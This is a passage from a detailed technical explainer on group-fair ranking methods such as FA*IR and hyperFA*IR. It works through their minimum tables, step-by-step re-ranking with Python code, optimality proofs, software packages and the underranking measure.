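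The target applies in full only to the first draw. Protected candidates leave the pool disproportionately fast, so their share of the remaining tickets shrinks and the list moves back toward the composition of the pool. The table compares the approximate average number of protected candidates in this example with the number expected from a coin fixed at 50%.

| Prefix | Fixed coin | Weighted draw |
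|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 5 (50%) | 4.9 (49%) |
| First 20 | 10 (50%) | 9.5 (47%) |
| First 50 | 25 (50%) | 21.3 (43%) |
| First 80 | 30 (38%) | 28.6 (36%) |
| All 100 | 30 (30%) | 30 (30%) |

The fixed coin picks a protected candidate 50% of the time until none are left, at around position 60, so about the last 40 candidates are all non-protected. The weighted draw spreads the 30 protected candidates over more of the list. The two methods give nearly the same result in the top ten of the 100 candidates, but in the top 50 the weighted draw gives the protected group about four fewer places on average. The guaranteed minimums are lower than these averages.

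Whether the fade is an advantage depends on what the target is for. An organization that has promised women half the places on a long shortlist would break that promise by using the weighted version. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues see the fade as protection for non-protected candidates, some of whom may belong to other disadvantaged groups. It can also help the protected group. If a quota for women is lower than their share of the pool, the weighted draw raises their share toward the pool's as the list goes on. The researchers expect this to make affirmative action more acceptable, and the Complexity Science Hub article presents it as an alternative to rigid quotas now that US Supreme Court rulings limit those in university admissions. Neither source tests public acceptance or examines whether a court would treat a weight based on group membership differently from a quota.

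The weight ω can also be used to estimate how strongly the process behind an existing ranking favored one group. The estimate is the value of ω that makes the observed ranking most plausible.

### Which model to use

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues recommend the hypergeometric model when the selection covers a large part of the pool (such as 30 out of 50 job applicants), when the protected group is small, or when the bottom of the list matters. They recommend the binomial model when the pool is very large or its size is unknown, as with the top ten results of a web search.

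Their example of a small group is a scholarship program with 100 applicants, five of them protected, and 15 awards. The chance that none of the five is among the first 15 is 44% under the hypergeometric model and 46% under the binomial, so both models set the minimum at zero, and using the more accurate hypergeometric model doesn't change the awards. In a single test at α = 0.1, the minimum reaches one at position 37 under the hypergeometric model and at position 45 under the binomial. A more accurate model cannot guarantee the group a place when chance alone would often leave it out. An organizer who wants at least one protected scholar among the 15 needs a weighted draw with a high target or an explicit rule.

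The researchers also note that hyperFA\*IR, like other post-processing methods, leaves biased scores uncorrected, and they say people should oversee its use. They add that it handles only two groups and uses the order of candidates without their scores, so it cannot tell a near-tie from a wide gap, and two people with almost equal scores may end up far apart in the ranking.

Follow-up work has so far done more to make the method easier to use than to extend the theory. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues have published a Python package with one-sided and two-sided tests, re-ranking and the weighted model. In April 2026 the Complexity Science Hub added *Ranks of Disparity*, an interactive website where users can try examples from admissions, hiring and scholarships or upload their own ranking. A version for several groups at once is still in progress.

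*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) also shuffles with fixed group sizes, but does so for the errors of a prediction model. Its test keeps the errors in order and reassigns the group labels at random. The test adds up the squared gaps between two groups' curves along the whole order, whereas hyperFA\*IR evaluates a list by its worst prefix. Many small gaps can therefore count as much as one large one in this test.

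## How protected candidates are moved up, step by step

Once the minimum table is computed, FA\*IR builds a new list by merging two queues, one for each group, while hyperFA\*IR moves candidates within the original list. Given the same table, the two procedures produce the same ranking, apart from ties.

This example has ten candidates in order of score, seven non-protected (a to g) and three protected (P1 to P3). The minimums below come from the binomial test with a target of 50% and α = 0.1, without the correction for repeated testing.

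| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a | b | c | d | e | P1 | f | g | P2 | P3 |
| Protected so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The list falls short at positions 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, by one candidate each time.

### Merging two queues

Zehlike and colleagues split the candidates into a protected and a non-protected queue, each in order of score. Their algorithm then fills the new list from the top, using two rules:

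1. If the number of protected candidates placed so far is below the minimum for the next position, take the first candidate in the protected queue.
2. Otherwise, compare the first candidates in the two queues and take the one with the higher score.

In the example, the rules lead to these choices:

| Position | Minimum | Protected candidates already placed | First in each queue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
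| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | a, then b, then c; P1 | a, b, c (rule 2) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | d; P1 | P1 (rule 1) |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | d, then e; P2 | d, e (rule 2) |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | f; P2 | P2 (rule 1) |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | f; P3 | f (rule 2) |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | g; P3 | P3 (rule 1) |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | g; nobody | g |

The result is a b c P1 d e P2 f P3 g.

Under rule 2, protected candidates whose scores earn them a high place keep it, and they count toward the minimum. If P1 had scored between a and b, the new list would begin with a, P1, b, c, d, e, and rule 1 would first apply at position 7.

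The method is greedy, meaning it fills each position permanently without considering later ones. Zehlike and colleagues note that it resembles the algorithm of Celis and colleagues for a single protected group.

### Moving people within the original list

In an appendix to their paper, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues describe a form that needs only one queue. It holds the positions of the protected candidates, which are 6, 9 and 10 in the example. The algorithm goes through the list from the top and keeps a count of protected candidates. At each position, one of three things happens:

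- If the candidate there is protected, the count goes up by one and the first entry leaves the queue.
- If the candidate is non-protected and the count meets the minimum, nothing changes.
- If the candidate is non-protected and the count is below the minimum, the algorithm takes the first position from the queue and inserts the person who holds it here. Everyone in between moves down one place, and the count goes up by one.

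The example needs three insertions:

| Shortfall at | Queue afterwards | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 6, 9, 10 | a b c d e P1 f g P2 P3 |
| Position 4 | 9, 10 | a b c **P1** d e f g P2 P3 |
| Position 7 | 10 | a b c P1 d e **P2** f g P3 |
| Position 9 | empty | a b c P1 d e P2 f **P3** g |

At position 4, which holds d, the count of protected candidates is zero and the minimum is one. The algorithm moves P1 up from position 6, which shifts d and e down to positions 5 and 6, where the minimum is now met. At position 7, which holds f, the count is one and the minimum is two, so the algorithm moves P2 up from position 9. Position 8 meets its minimum with two protected candidates. Position 9 now holds g, and the minimum there is three, so the algorithm moves P3 up from position 10.

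In Python, the whole procedure takes about a dozen lines. The language counts from zero, so `m[0]` is the minimum at position 1.

```python
def rerank(people, protected, m):
    people = list(people)
    queue = [i for i, x in enumerate(people) if x in protected]
    count = 0
    for i in range(len(people)):
        if people[i] in protected:
            queue.pop(0)
            count += 1
        elif count < m[i]:
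            people.insert(i, people.pop(queue.pop(0)))
            count += 1
    return people
```

In a longer example in the documentation of *Fair search core for Python*, only one candidate has to be moved up. Fourteen non-protected candidates rank above six protected ones. For a target of 25%, the corrected minimums require at least one protected candidate by position 9 and two by position 16. The first protected candidate therefore moves from position 15 to position 9, and the six candidates in positions 9 to 14 each drop one place. The second protected candidate is already at position 16, which meets the second minimum.

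### Why one pass is enough

The procedure never goes back to an earlier position or inserts more than one person at a time. This works because the minimum number of protected candidates rises by at most one from each position to the next.

To see why, suppose that *x* protected candidates are enough for the first *i* places. Any random list with at most *x* protected candidates in the first *i* places has at most *x* + 1 in the first *i* + 1, because the extra place adds at most one. The probability of *x* + 1 or fewer in the longer prefix is therefore at least as high as the probability of *x* or fewer in the shorter one. So *x* + 1 protected candidates are enough for the longer prefix, as long as the significance level is the same at every position. The argument holds whether the random lists come from coin tosses, shuffles or weighted draws.

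A shortfall can appear only when the next candidate is non-protected. If the list met the minimum at the previous position and the next candidate is protected, the number of protected candidates rises by one and the minimum rises by at most one, so the list still meets it. If the next candidate is non-protected, the shortfall is at most one, and inserting one protected candidate removes it.

The people who move down are also all non-protected. The algorithm always inserts the next protected candidate in the list, so no other protected candidate is between the old and new positions. This preserves the order within each group. The positions stored in the queue also stay correct, because each insertion changes only the part of the list above the protected candidates still in the queue. In the example, P2 is still at position 9 after P1 has moved from 6 to 4.

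The published pseudocode keeps one list of names and a second list of ones and zeros that marks who is protected. Moving a protected candidate up shifts every name between the old and new positions, but the code changes only two entries in the second list: it sets the new position to 1 and the old one to 0. The entries in between were all 0, so they stay 0 after the shift.

A handwritten table may break the rule that the minimum rises by at most one per position. Suppose a company wants at least two women in the first five places and enters the minimums 0, 0, 0, 0, 2. If the first five candidates are all men, either form places a woman at position 5 and moves on, leaving the list one woman short. Working backward through the table and raising any entry that is more than one below the next corrects this. The table becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, and the two women take positions 4 and 5.

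The pseudocode of Cartier van Dissel and colleagues can also miscount with such a table, because it checks for a shortfall before checking whether the current candidate is protected. If the minimum jumps by two at a protected candidate, that candidate is also next in the queue. The code then inserts them into the place they already hold, counts them twice and marks them as non-protected. The Python version above avoids this by checking the group first, but it would still leave the list one protected candidate short.

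The same procedure can enforce a maximum number of protected candidates, an adaptation that Cartier van Dissel and colleagues mention. Allowing at most two protected candidates in the first five places is the same as requiring at least three non-protected ones, so the user can swap the two groups and convert each maximum in the table to a minimum. Enforcing a minimum and a maximum together requires more than one queue.

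### Why both forms give the same list

Suppose both forms have filled the first few places identically. In the second form, the remaining candidates are still in their original order, because insertions never change their order. The first of them is therefore the higher-scoring of the two candidates at the front of FA\*IR's queues. If that candidate can take the next place without a shortfall, both forms choose them. If not, both choose the next protected candidate. The lists therefore match at every position, and the proof that they change as little as possible applies to both.

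The second form needs only the order of candidates, not their scores, so it also works for a ranking that a committee has agreed on by discussion. FA\*IR takes scores as input but uses them only to determine who ranks higher. Without scores, the two-queue form can compare candidates' positions in the original list instead.

### Where results can differ

If the two candidates at the front of FA\*IR's queues have the same score, the protected one goes first. The other form keeps tied candidates in their original order. Suppose f, g, P2 and P3 all have the same score. At position 8, FA\*IR compares f with P3 and chooses P3, although the minimum does not require it. The result is a b c P1 d e P2 P3 f g, with f one place lower than before. The two forms are certain to produce the same ranking only if the original list also places protected candidates first when scores are tied.

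Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.postprocessing.fair_topk.transformer*, part of an open-source library, checks a list before re-ranking it and returns it unchanged if it passes. If the list fails at any position, the program rebuilds it and puts protected candidates first in every tie. A shortfall at position 30 can therefore change the order of two equally scored people at positions 3 and 4.

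In the hypergeometric version, the simulation sets α_c to a value that the probability *F* can take, so some prefixes fall exactly on the boundary. In the earlier pool of ten with five protected candidates, α_c is 10/120, which is exactly the probability that the first three places all go to non-protected candidates. Such a prefix fails the test as the paper describes it, but passes under the function that the re-ranking pseudocode uses to set the minimums.

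In this small pool, the test rejects 4.0% of random orders if prefixes on the boundary pass and 14.3% if they fail, which is more than the permitted 10%. The pseudocode's rule, which passes them, is therefore better, but a rounding error in the last digit could still give a prefix the wrong result.

Cartier van Dissel and colleagues call the re-ranking fully deterministic, which is true for a given α_c. But the simulation estimates α_c from random lists, so two runs can give slightly different values, which can change the minimums and therefore the rankings. An organization that may have to explain a decision later should keep the table of minimums it used.

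### Running time

Zehlike and colleagues give FA\*IR's running time as O(*n* + *k* log *k*) for a list of *k* people from a pool of *n*, assuming that *k* is well below *n*. The first term covers reading the whole pool once, and the second covers sorting the best *k* candidates of each group. For 100 places and a million profiles, reading the pool is nearly all the work. If both groups are already sorted, they give the running time as O(*k* log *k*). Once the table of minimums has been computed, merging the two groups takes at most one comparison per place.

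The other form goes through the list once, but it also has to shift candidates down to make room for each insertion. A protected candidate who moves up two places shifts two others down by one, so the total number of shifts is the sum of the places moved up. In the example, P1 and P2 move up two places each and P3 moves up one, which makes five shifts.

The worst case is a list with the whole protected group at the bottom. If 500 non-protected candidates precede 500 protected ones, and at least half of every prefix, rounded down, must be protected, the first protected candidate moves up 499 places, the second 498, and so on, for a total of 124,750 shifts. Doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples that total. The binomial minimums would require fewer shifts.

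Even this takes little time compared with calculating the table. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues estimate that their simulation takes one step per position per random list if the program can calculate the probabilities directly. For 1,000 positions and 100,000 random lists, that is 100 million steps. If the program has to estimate the probabilities from the random lists, it must also sort the results at every position. In FA\*IR, the search for α_c is likewise the slow part.

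### When protected candidates run out

FA\*IR can always meet its minimums if each group has at least *k* candidates for a list of *k* places. Zehlike and colleagues warn that with fewer, the top of the list will meet them but the end may not. Adding two more non-protected candidates to the end of the example makes the list 12 places long, and the binomial minimum at position 12 is four. The pool has only three protected candidates, so the first 11 prefixes pass and the last one fails. Running out of non-protected candidates doesn't cause a failure, because protected candidates can fill the remaining places.

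The published version of FA\*IR leaves out these special cases for clarity, so each program has to handle them. Holistic AI's code fills the remaining places from the other group, or returns a shorter list if both groups have run out. It gives no warning that the list is below its minimum number of protected candidates, so a user who needs the guarantee has to check the finished list.

Under the hypergeometric model, the re-ranking cannot run out of protected candidates to move up. The minimum never exceeds the number of protected candidates in the pool, because a shuffled list cannot contain more than that. So whenever a prefix has fewer protected candidates than the minimum, at least one more must be further down the list. The same is true of the weighted draw.

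For the ten candidates in the example, three of them protected, a single hypergeometric test at α = 0.1 requires one protected candidate by position 5, two by position 8 and three by position 10. The re-ranked list is a b c d P1 e f P2 g P3, with P1 and P2 each moved up one place. These minimums are lower than those in the example because they are based on the group's 30% share of the pool instead of a 50% target. A binomial test with a 30% target requires only one protected candidate, by position 7, so it would not change the original list.

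The software can only move up candidates it receives, and these may be far fewer than the people who could fill the places. *A Tool For Fairness in Ranked Search Results* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2020) describes a plug-in for the search engine Elasticsearch that reorders the engine's usual results within a window the user sets. In the sample query on GitHub's *fairsearch fair for elasticsearch* page, the number of results and the window are both 25, so the plug-in cannot bring in anyone from below the window.

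In the XING search for economists, a plug-in that received only the first ten profiles would have nobody to move up, because the only woman among them is already at the top. With all 40 profiles and a corrected target of 50%, it could move a second woman up to position 9. But the number of profiles it receives is also the *k* used to calculate the minimums, so increasing that number lowers the guarantee for the first page.

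### Software

The re-ranking step is short enough to write from scratch and test against the example above. A package is mainly useful for calculating the minimum table. Few packages that implement the method have had a recent release.

The newest package is hyperfair, by Cartier van Dissel and colleagues. According to pepy.tech's *hyperfair* page, the latest version, 0.1.3, dates from June 20, 2025. It takes a list of ones and zeros in ranked order, and users should check that the best candidate comes first after they load their data. According to a comment in the documentation, users should set the option `ascending` to true if higher scores are better. This is the opposite of the option's usual meaning in pandas, the data library the package works with. People who do not program can use the Complexity Science Hub's website instead.

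Holistic AI's library includes FA\*IR under the name FairTopK. The library's last release was on March 3, 2025, according to maintainer Gabriel Badila's PyPI page. FairTopK can process many searches at once and stores each minimum table for reuse. It compares scores between the two groups but does not sort candidates within each group, so the input must already be sorted.

The original Python package, fairsearchcore, is useful mainly as a reference. PyPI lists its last release as February 24, 2019. The package accepts target shares from 2% to 98% and significance levels from 0.01 to 0.15. The installation command in its documentation misspells the package's name, so copying it won't install the right package.

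In principle, the Elasticsearch plug-in is the most convenient, because a developer only has to add the protected attribute, the target share and the significance level to an ordinary search query. It reorders the results only if they fail the test. However, the installation instructions on GitHub are for Elasticsearch 6.2.4. According to endoflife.date, a major version is maintained for 30 months or until 18 months after the next major version appears, whichever is later. Version 6 passed that point years ago, so it is a poor choice for a system that holds applicants' personal data.

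The PyPI page for FairRankTune, a newer Python toolkit for fair ranking, lists only two re-ranking methods, DetConstSort and Epsilon-Greedy. DetConstSort is one of the LinkedIn algorithms of Geyik and colleagues, and Epsilon-Greedy uses randomness. Neither uses a minimum table from a statistical test, so the toolkit can measure the fairness of a list that FA\*IR has produced but cannot produce one itself.

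## How small the changes are and who bears them

For a given table of minimum protected counts, FA\*IR minimizes the largest loss any one candidate suffers, the number of pairs whose order changes from the original ranking, and the total number of places moved. It does not always minimize the number of candidates who must be removed and reinserted to produce the new ranking. Only non-protected candidates lose places.

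### The worst-treated candidate

Zehlike and colleagues measure a candidate's loss by comparing the candidate's score with the lowest score ranked above it. If that lowest score is below the candidate's own, the loss is the difference. Otherwise the loss is zero.

Suppose the ten candidates from the earlier example have these scores:

| Candidate | a | b | c | d | e | P1 | f | g | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
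| Score | 98 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 |

With a target of 50%, FA\*IR reorders them as a b c P1 d e P2 f P3 g. Candidate d has 90 points but now ranks below P1, who has 50, so d loses 40 points. Candidates e, f and g lose 10 points each.

Ordering utility is the largest loss among the people in the list, written as a negative number, which here is −40. Selection utility is the largest loss among the people left out, also written as a negative number. If only the first seven places lead to an interview, P2 gets the last interview with 35 points and f misses out with 45, so selection utility is −10.

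Zehlike and colleagues prove that FA\*IR achieves the best selection utility of all lists that meet the minimum table and preserve in-group order. Among the lists that tie on selection utility, it also has the best ordering utility.

The proof for selection utility uses the in-group order. A list of length *k* with *x* protected candidates must contain the best *x* protected and the best *k* − *x* non-protected candidates, so the loss depends only on *x*. FA\*IR places a protected candidate ahead of a higher-scoring non-protected one only where the table requires it, so *x* is never larger than necessary.

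Candidates cannot lose ordering utility to members of their own group. A loss arises only when a non-protected candidate ranks below a lower-scoring protected one, and FA\*IR allows this only where the prefix would otherwise have too few protected candidates. In the example, the first four places must include a protected candidate, so at least one of a, b, c and d must rank below someone with 50 points or fewer. The smallest possible loss is 40 points, for d.

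Both guarantees concern only the worst-treated candidate. The list a b c P1 d P2 P3 e f g also meets the table's minimums, and its largest loss is also 40 points. But e loses 30 points instead of 10, and f loses 15. FA\*IR would not produce this list, but it has the same ordering utility as the list FA\*IR does produce.

Zehlike and colleagues measured the largest losses in several rankings, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1. The fourth column shows how far the candidate with the largest loss fell.

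| Ranking | Protected group and target | Largest loss of score | Places fallen | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants, top 1,000 | Black defendants, 50% | 0.203 | 319 | 0.986 |
| Defendants, top 1,000 | Men, 80% | 0.119 | 161 | 1.000 |
| Defendants, top 1,000 | Women, 20% | 0.224 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Loan applicants, top 100 | Under 25, 20% | 0.044 | 7 | 0.998 |
| Loan applicants, top 100 | Under 35, 60% | 0.114 | 30 | 0.991 |
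| SAT test takers, top 1,500 | Women, 60% | 0.017 | 365 | 1.000 |

A candidate can fall many places without ending up below anyone who scored much lower. The SAT is a US college admissions test, then scored out of 2,400 points, and many of the best test takers had nearly the same score. So although the worst-treated candidate fell 365 places, the people moved ahead had scored at most about 40 points less. In the ranking of defendants with women as the protected group, one man fell only one place, but the person moved ahead of him had a score 0.224 lower. In all of these experiments, the largest such gap in scores was no greater than under a rival method that adjusts the scores themselves.

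NDCG hardly registers either kind of harm, because it adds up scores over the whole list.

### Counting the pairs that change order

Kendall tau distance counts every pair of candidates whose order changed, so it takes all candidates into account. The distance between FA\*IR's list and the original follows directly from the minimum table.

Let *o(i)* be the number of protected candidates in the first *i* positions of the original list. The number in the first *i* positions of FA\*IR's list is the larger of *o(i)* and the minimum *m(i)*. As long as the original list has enough protected candidates, FA\*IR follows it. Once the original falls short, FA\*IR adds a protected candidate only when the minimum rises, so its count stays at the minimum until the original catches up.

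| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original count, *o(i)* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Minimum, *m(i)* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

When a protected candidate moves up one place past a non-protected one, exactly one pair changes order and exactly one prefix gains a protected candidate. The number of pairs in a new order is therefore the sum of the original list's shortfalls:

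$$\sum_{i} \max\bigl(0,\; m(i) - o(i)\bigr)$$

In the example, the sum is 5. The five pairs that change order are P1 with d and e, P2 with f and g, and P3 with g. The other 40 pairs keep their order.

No list that meets the table is closer to the original than FA\*IR's in Kendall tau distance, which is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbors that turns one list into the other. A swap between positions *i* and *i* + 1 changes who is in the first *i* places but doesn't affect who is in any other prefix, and it changes the number of protected candidates in those *i* places by at most one. Producing a list that meets the table therefore takes at least one swap for each missing protected candidate in each prefix. Here that is at least five swaps, and FA\*IR makes exactly five.

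FA\*IR's list is also the only one that meets the minimums with just five swaps. None of the five can swap two members of the same group, since that would not fill a shortfall. The swaps also cannot raise the count of protected candidates above the minimum at any prefix where the original list fell short. These two restrictions determine which group gets each position and the order within each group. Candidates with tied scores keep their original order.

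The argument relies on the minimum rising by at most one per position, as it does in both the FA\*IR and hyperFA\*IR tables. It does not use the scores, so an organization can calculate the total change from the table and each candidate's group alone.

The size of the change depends heavily on which table of minimums is used. With a target of 30% instead of 50%, the binomial test leaves the original list unchanged. The plain rule of *p·i* rounded down requires one protected candidate by position 4, two by position 7 and three by position 10. The closest list that meets these minimums is a b c P1 d e P2 f g P3, which reverses the order of four pairs. A 30% target with the plain rule changes the list almost as much as a 50% target with the binomial test.

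### Places moved and total score

Another common measure, the Spearman footrule, adds up how many places each candidate moves in either direction. *Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic result that the footrule always lies between one and two times the Kendall tau distance. For FA\*IR it is exactly twice that distance. In the example, the protected candidates move up five places in total and the non-protected candidates move down five, so the footrule is ten.

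This is also the smallest total possible. If the first *i* places are two protected candidates short, at least two candidates must move into those places and two others must move out. Adding up these minimum crossings over every prefix gives twice the sum of the shortfalls.

Several lists can tie for the smallest footrule distance, but only one has the smallest Kendall tau distance. Suppose the original ranking is N1 N2 P and a minimum requires the protected candidate, P, to come first. In P N1 N2, both non-protected candidates fall one place. In P N2 N1, N1 falls two places and N2 stays put. The footrule is 4 for both lists, but P N2 N1 reverses three pairs instead of two. FA\*IR produces P N1 N2, which spreads the loss over both non-protected candidates.

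FA\*IR's list also has the highest NDCG of all lists that meet the table's minimums. In every prefix, it has the highest total score the minimum allows, because including any other permitted number of protected candidates would mean replacing someone with a lower-scoring person. A list that is best in every prefix is also best under any measure that adds up scores and gives less weight to lower positions. In the example, the NDCG is 0.99, even though someone with 90 points ranks below someone with 50.

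### Results for other kinds of constraint

*Fair Rank Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2023) studies how to find the fair ranking closest to the original, with any number of groups, each with its own minimum and maximum share. If only one prefix matters, such as the top ten, the algorithm first selects the required minimum from each group. It then goes down the original list and fills the remaining places with anyone whose group has not reached its maximum. The selected candidates come first, followed by everyone else, with both sets kept in their original order. The paper proves that no fair ranking is closer to the original in Kendall tau distance.

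For several prefixes, the same procedure is applied to the longest one, then to the next shorter one, and so on. This result covers only prefixes whose length is a multiple of a fixed block size, chosen so that every group's share of a block is a whole number. A minimum of 30%, for example, requires blocks of at least ten places, and prefixes that end partway through a block are not covered. An earlier version of the paper claimed a result for every prefix beyond a certain length, but that claim was withdrawn after mistakes were found in the handling of rounding.

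They also study the Ulam distance, which is the smallest number of people one has to remove and reinsert to turn one list into the other. It is harder to minimize. With two groups, the running time of their method grows with the fourth power of the list's length.

FA\*IR does not always minimize the Ulam distance. In the example, it moves three people, but moving only P3 to position 4 and g to the end also meets the table's minimums. However, the resulting order, a b c P3 d e P1 f P2 g, puts the lowest-scoring protected candidate ahead of the other two and reverses seven pairs instead of five.

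Ando and Yokoi (2026), in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints*, prove that a greedy algorithm is optimal for a much wider range of constraints. They describe the permitted sets of top candidates as matroids, which are systems of sets where taking the best available element at each step always gives the best set overall. When several prefixes have requirements, each matroid must fit the next one in a particular way, forming a sequence called a flag matroid. For any flag matroid, the greedy algorithm finds the one permitted list closest to the original in Kendall tau distance.

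The proof compares the greedy list with the best list for every other permitted choice of top candidates. A chain of swaps leads from the greedy list to each of these lists, and every swap puts one more pair out of its original order. The greedy list is therefore the closest to the original order.

Ando and Yokoi's rule for combining minimum and maximum shares does not cover FA\*IR's tables. It lets a minimum grow at most in proportion to the length of the prefix. From six places to seven, a minimum of one could grow to at most 7/6, which rounds down to one, but the minimum in the example table rises to two.

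A more general construction in the same paper does cover these tables, although the paper does not discuss this case. Each position can be treated as adding one seat, which is reserved for a protected candidate if the minimum rises there and open to anyone if it doesn't. A set of *i* candidates can fill the first *i* seats exactly when it includes at least *m(i)* protected candidates. Adding seats one by one always produces a flag matroid, so the theorem applies, and it agrees with the direct argument from shortfalls.

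Ando and Yokoi also found a gap in the proof by Chakraborty and colleagues for several prefixes. That proof improves a list by swapping two candidates, but a swap that meets the limit for one prefix can break the limit for another. Their example has a group with two members, A1 and A2, and allows at most one of them in the first two places and two in the first four. The list A1 C B1 B2 A2 meets both limits. Swapping C and A2 restores the original order, A1 A2 B1 B2 C, but puts both members of the group in the first two places. The new proof confirms that the theorem is correct.

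Greedy methods can change a ranking more than necessary when the limits for different prefixes use different groups. In Ando and Yokoi's example with 12 candidates, the limits for the first six places use different groups from the limits for the first eight. A greedy method that starts with the shorter prefix and one that starts with the longer prefix both reverse 21 pairs, although 20 would be enough.

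The guarantee also applies only to a single original list. Suppose two recruiters rank the same candidates and the employer wants a list that is as close as possible to both. This is easy without constraints, but Ando and Yokoi prove that it becomes NP-hard when the top positions have limits on how many members of each group they can include, so an efficient exact method probably does not exist. They also give an efficient method for any number of lists and prefixes. It produces a list whose total distance from the original lists is at most 2.881 times the smallest possible.

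### Who moves down

Non-protected candidates fall one place for each lower-scoring protected candidate who moves ahead of them.

A fall matters most when it takes a candidate below a cutoff. If only the first *i* candidates get an interview, the number of non-protected candidates who lose theirs equals the shortfall at position *i*. They are always the lowest-scoring non-protected candidates who would otherwise have been invited. In the example, e loses an interview if the cutoff is at five, f loses one if it is at seven, and nobody does if it is at six. Candidate d has by far the largest loss of score but misses out only if the cutoff is at four.

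In tests by Zehlike and colleagues, re-ranking moved about 210 defendants out of the top 1,000 to make room for Black defendants. It also moved 26 loan applicants aged 35 or over out of the top 100 and about 120 men out of the top 1,500 SAT test takers.

The falls are longest when the whole protected group starts at the bottom. The first *i* places of the new list then contain *m(i)* protected and *i* − *m(i)* non-protected candidates. If the minimum is close to *p·i*, the non-protected candidate at position *t* ends up at about

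$$\frac{t}{1-p}$$

The person in 50th place moves to about 100th with a target of 50% and to about 71st with a target of 30%.

The binomial test reduces this effect, especially near the top of the ranking. The next table shows the approximate factor by which position numbers grow in this worst case, for a target of 50%. It compares the plain rule with the binomial test, before and after correcting for repeated testing.

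| End of the prefix | *p·i*, rounded down | Single test, α = 0.1 | Corrected for *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Position 50 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Position 100 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The test's tolerance weakens the guarantee for protected candidates, but it also keeps the highest-scoring non-protected candidates from being moved down. With the single test, the first three places never change, however the groups are distributed.

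### Underranking

*On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020) proposes measuring the worst fall in a list by underranking, the largest factor by which any candidate's position number grows. In the example, d falls from 4 to 5 and g from 8 to 10, both a factor of 1.25. The factors for e and f are smaller, so the underranking is 1.25.

Underranking is a ratio, so a fall from first to second place counts as much as one from 50th to 100th. It also limits how many people can drop out of the top of the list. With an underranking of 1.25, at least four of the original top five must stay in the top five.

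Gorantla and colleagues argue that worst-case guarantees like this suit recruitment, school admissions and health care, where unfairness to one person can be critical, while averages are better suited to web search and recommendations. They also show that one list can have a higher NDCG than another but worse underranking.

They prove that some underranking is unavoidable. Suppose a ranking begins with *n* non-protected candidates, and at least a share *p* of every block of places must go to the protected group. If the underranking is γ, all *n* must still be within the first γ*n* places. But non-protected candidates can hold at most a share 1 − *p* of those places, so γ must be at least

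$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

With the least favorable starting order, this is 1.43 for a minimum share of 30%, 2 for 50% and 10 for 90%. A list that already has enough protected candidates in every block needs no change.

Gorantla and colleagues note that earlier methods with minimums for every prefix had no guarantee on underranking. For a single protected group, the minimum table implies such a guarantee, because no list that meets the same table has lower underranking than FA\*IR's. For example, g falls from position 8 to position 10. The table requires at least three protected candidates in the first nine places, which leaves room for at most six of the seven non-protected candidates who started in the top eight. Any list that meets the table must therefore place one of those seven at position 10 or lower, which multiplies that person's position number by at least 10/8, or 1.25. The same reasoning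 applies to everyone who moves down.

### Rearranging the list in blocks

Gorantla and colleagues also designed an algorithm that limits underranking directly. It checks blocks of places instead of prefixes. With the ten candidates, a minimum share of 30% and blocks of ten, it works as follows:

1. Three places in each block must go to protected candidates, so at most seven are free for others. The algorithm divides the original list into batches of seven and puts each batch at the start of a new block. Candidates a b c d e P1 f take places 1 to 7, and g P2 P3 take places 11 to 13.
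2. It fills the gaps from the top with candidates from further down. Until a block has three protected candidates, only protected candidates qualify. P2 and P3 therefore take places 8 and 9, and g takes place 10.
3. It closes any remaining gaps by moving people up.

The resulting ranking is a b c d e P1 f P2 P3 g. Only the first step moves anyone down, and it can multiply a position number by at most 10/7, or about 1.43. When each group's share of a block is a whole number, as here, this factor equals the lower bound, so no algorithm can guarantee less underranking in the worst case.

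The algorithm does not aim for the smallest change. It moved g down two places even though the original list already had three protected candidates among its ten places. It also does not control the order within a block, and the first five names in this list include no protected candidate.

Its advantage is that the guarantee applies throughout the list. With smaller blocks, every stretch of a given length contains close to the required share, wherever it starts. If the top candidates accept other jobs and leave, the rest of the list is still balanced. A minimum for prefixes does not ensure this. Even with a target of 50%, FA\*IR allows a list with ten protected candidates at the top and ten non-protected candidates in the next ten places.

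Gorantla and colleagues compared their block algorithm with FA\*IR on records of loan applicants and criminal defendants. They varied the target around each group's share of the data and examined the top 20, 40 and 100 places. In most tests, the two methods had similar underranking, but FA\*IR included fewer protected candidates. For Black defendants, FA\*IR had less underranking but left their share well below the target. The exact method of Celis and colleagues matched the block algorithm on representation but had worse underranking. Gorantla and colleagues conclude that their algorithm best balances representation and underranking. It was also faster than FA\*IR, taking 1.1 seconds rather than 3.0 to rank 100 places.

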